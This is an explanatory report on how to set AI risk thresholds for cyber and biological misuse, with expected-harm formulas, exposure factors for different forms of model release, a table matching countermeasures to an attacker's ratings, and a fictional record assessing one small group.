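To calculate the harm due to AI, the paper subtracts the result without AI from the result with it for each kind of attack, and adds up the differences. It then multiplies the total by an exposure factor that depends on how the company releases the model. The factor is 1 for public access through the company's own computers, lower for access limited to vetted users, and can be higher than 1 if the company publishes the weights.

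Suppose there are ten attempts a year, AI raises the chance of success from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent, and a success kills 1,000 people:

without AI: 10 × 0.001 × 1,000 = 10 expected deaths a year

with AI: 10 × 0.002 × 1,000 = 20 expected deaths a year

Public access therefore adds ten expected deaths a year. Access for vetted users only would add 0.5 if its exposure factor is 0.05, and publishing the weights would add 20 if its factor is 2. The same model could be tolerable under one form of release but not another, and a threshold based only on the model's capabilities would not reflect that difference.

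The researchers filled in this formula for cyber attacks, which are common enough to leave records. They estimated that public access to a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion of harm a year. Vetting would have to cut exposure to about 1.5 per cent of its level under public access to bring that harm below $1 billion, a reference figure taken from a Californian law. Most of the inputs, including the exposure factors, are the researchers' own estimates, and they describe the results as illustrative.

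The researchers did not calculate a number for biology, because they set no values for attempts or harm. They concluded that the evidence is too thin for a usable threshold. The companies' lower thresholds are similar, since CB-1, High and Google DeepMind's level all concern help for people with limited expertise or means. But the researchers say these thresholds agree only in wording, and they prefer to base a common threshold on measurements.

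Under the threshold they describe, experts would estimate how much AI helps at each stage of an attack, giving a range for each estimate, and a simulation would combine the answers. The threshold would be met if, at the 90th percentile of the simulations, AI multiplied the chance of success by more than a factor chosen in advance, such as two. Read literally, that means acting when there is at least a one in ten chance that the true factor is above two, which is fairly cautious. The increase would also have to come mainly from the stages that stop most people now. Better information alone wouldn't count, because current models already score about as high as the tests of it can measure.

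Nobody has published those estimates in the form the proposal needs. Even with them, a ratio would leave out how many people would die. An attack that kills 60 people would exceed the Californian law's limit of 50 deaths in one incident but fall far short of CB-2. The researchers present their method as a way to decide where to set thresholds, and leave the release decision to a fuller assessment of the risk and safeguards. In biology, the formula can support little more than that, though it does show which numbers are missing.

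### Matching measures to inputs

The four ratings are more useful than the total for choosing what to do about an actor, because each input responds to different measures.

| Input | Measures that can lower it | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Desire | Deterrence, such as likely punishment or loss of supporters | Weak against someone who expects to die |
| Expectation | Visible detection, and refusals by chatbots | Works only if the actor knows about it |
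| Knowledge | Filters, control of accounts, protection of model weights | Doesn't remove what the actor has already learned |
| Resources | Checks on orders and customers, control of access to laboratories | Weaker against states and insiders |

Some useful measures don't lower any of the ratings. If police watch a group in secret, its members stay just as confident and capable, but the police may stop them in time. Vaccines and treatments mostly reduce the harm an attack would cause, which the score leaves out. An agency that judged its work by whether scores fell would undervalue both secret surveillance and medical preparation.

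Points are also a poor guide to which measure prevents the most harm. The hypothetical example in the table below starts with an actor who rates 5 for desire, 4 for expectation, 3 for knowledge and 4 for resources. A successful attack would kill 1,000 people, or 100 if hospitals had a good treatment ready.

| Measure (constructed) | Ratings | Total | Yearly chance of success | Expected deaths a year |
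|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5-4-3-4 | 16 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 |
| A chatbot refuses to help | 5-2-3-4 | 14 | 1 in 2,000 | 0.5 |
| Treatment ready in hospitals | 5-4-3-4 | 16 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1 |
| Checks on purchases | 5-4-3-3 | 15 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.01 |

The refusal lowers the score most but saves the fewest lives, because the actor loses confidence but keeps everything he needs. The checks change the score by only one point, but they deny him something essential, which cuts his chance of success a hundredfold. The treatment prevents 90% of the expected deaths without changing the score.

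The checks would help much less if the actor had other ways to get what he lacked. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* points out that acquiring and releasing can each happen by more than one route, so an attacker needs only one of them to work. With three independent routes that each have a 10 per cent chance, the chance that at least one works is:

1 − 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 27.1 per cent

Closing one route lowers this to 19 per cent, a reduction of less than a third. An assessor should therefore lower the resources rating only if the measure covers every route the actor could realistically use. The same calculation supports making checks consistent across suppliers.

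### A record for one constructed actor

The score is easiest to use and hardest to misuse when the total is reported with all the information used to produce it. The record below describes a fictional group of four people, one of them a laboratory technician, who have left a larger political movement. The attack is defined as making at least ten people ill by biological means within twelve months. The AI system is a public chatbot with its safeguards on, as it stood in October 2026.

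| Input | Without AI | With AI | Range with AI | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desire | 4 | 4 | 2–4 | Two sources report talk of biological harm. One member gave up a job to work on the plan. The group no longer depends on the movement's supporters. |
| Expectation | 2 | 3 | 2–4 | In messages, the technician first doubted the plan, then thought it might work and kept asking for reassurance. |
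| Knowledge | 2 | 3 | 2–3 | The technician has four years of routine laboratory work. A specialist found serious errors in the first plan and judged the later one mostly sound. |
| Resources | 3 | 3 | 3–4 | The group has money, people, time and equipment. A supplier refused its order for materials. |
| Total | 11 | 13 | 9–15 | |

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Band | Medium (4-3-3-3), with a range from minimum to medium |
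| Change due to AI | Best guess +2, range 0 to +3, rated directly from the messages and the two plans |
| Confidence | Moderate for knowledge and resources, low for desire and expectation |
| Missing input | Materials. Two of the four raters think the group might still get them within the year, so the raters did not rule it out. |
| Consequence if successful | 10 to 300 people ill and 0 to 15 deaths, estimated separately by two public-health specialists. They think an epidemic very unlikely but can't exclude it. |
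| Dissent | One rater gives desire a 2. She thinks both sources are repeating the same rumour, and that the member left the job to organise protests. |
| Decision supported | Examine this group before the others on the current list, and keep the check on materials in place |
| Decisions not supported | Releasing or withdrawing the chatbot, setting a budget, or calling the risk acceptable |
| Review date | 5 January 2027, or earlier if the group obtains materials, the chatbot or its safeguards change, or a source withdraws a claim |

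With the dissenting rater's 2 for desire, the total falls from 13 to 11 and the band stays medium. The raters disagree about whether the group wants to use biological means at all, and nobody could tell that from the word "medium". The investigators should start by finding out whether the two sources spoke to each other, since that would do more to settle the disagreement than a third opinion on the plan.
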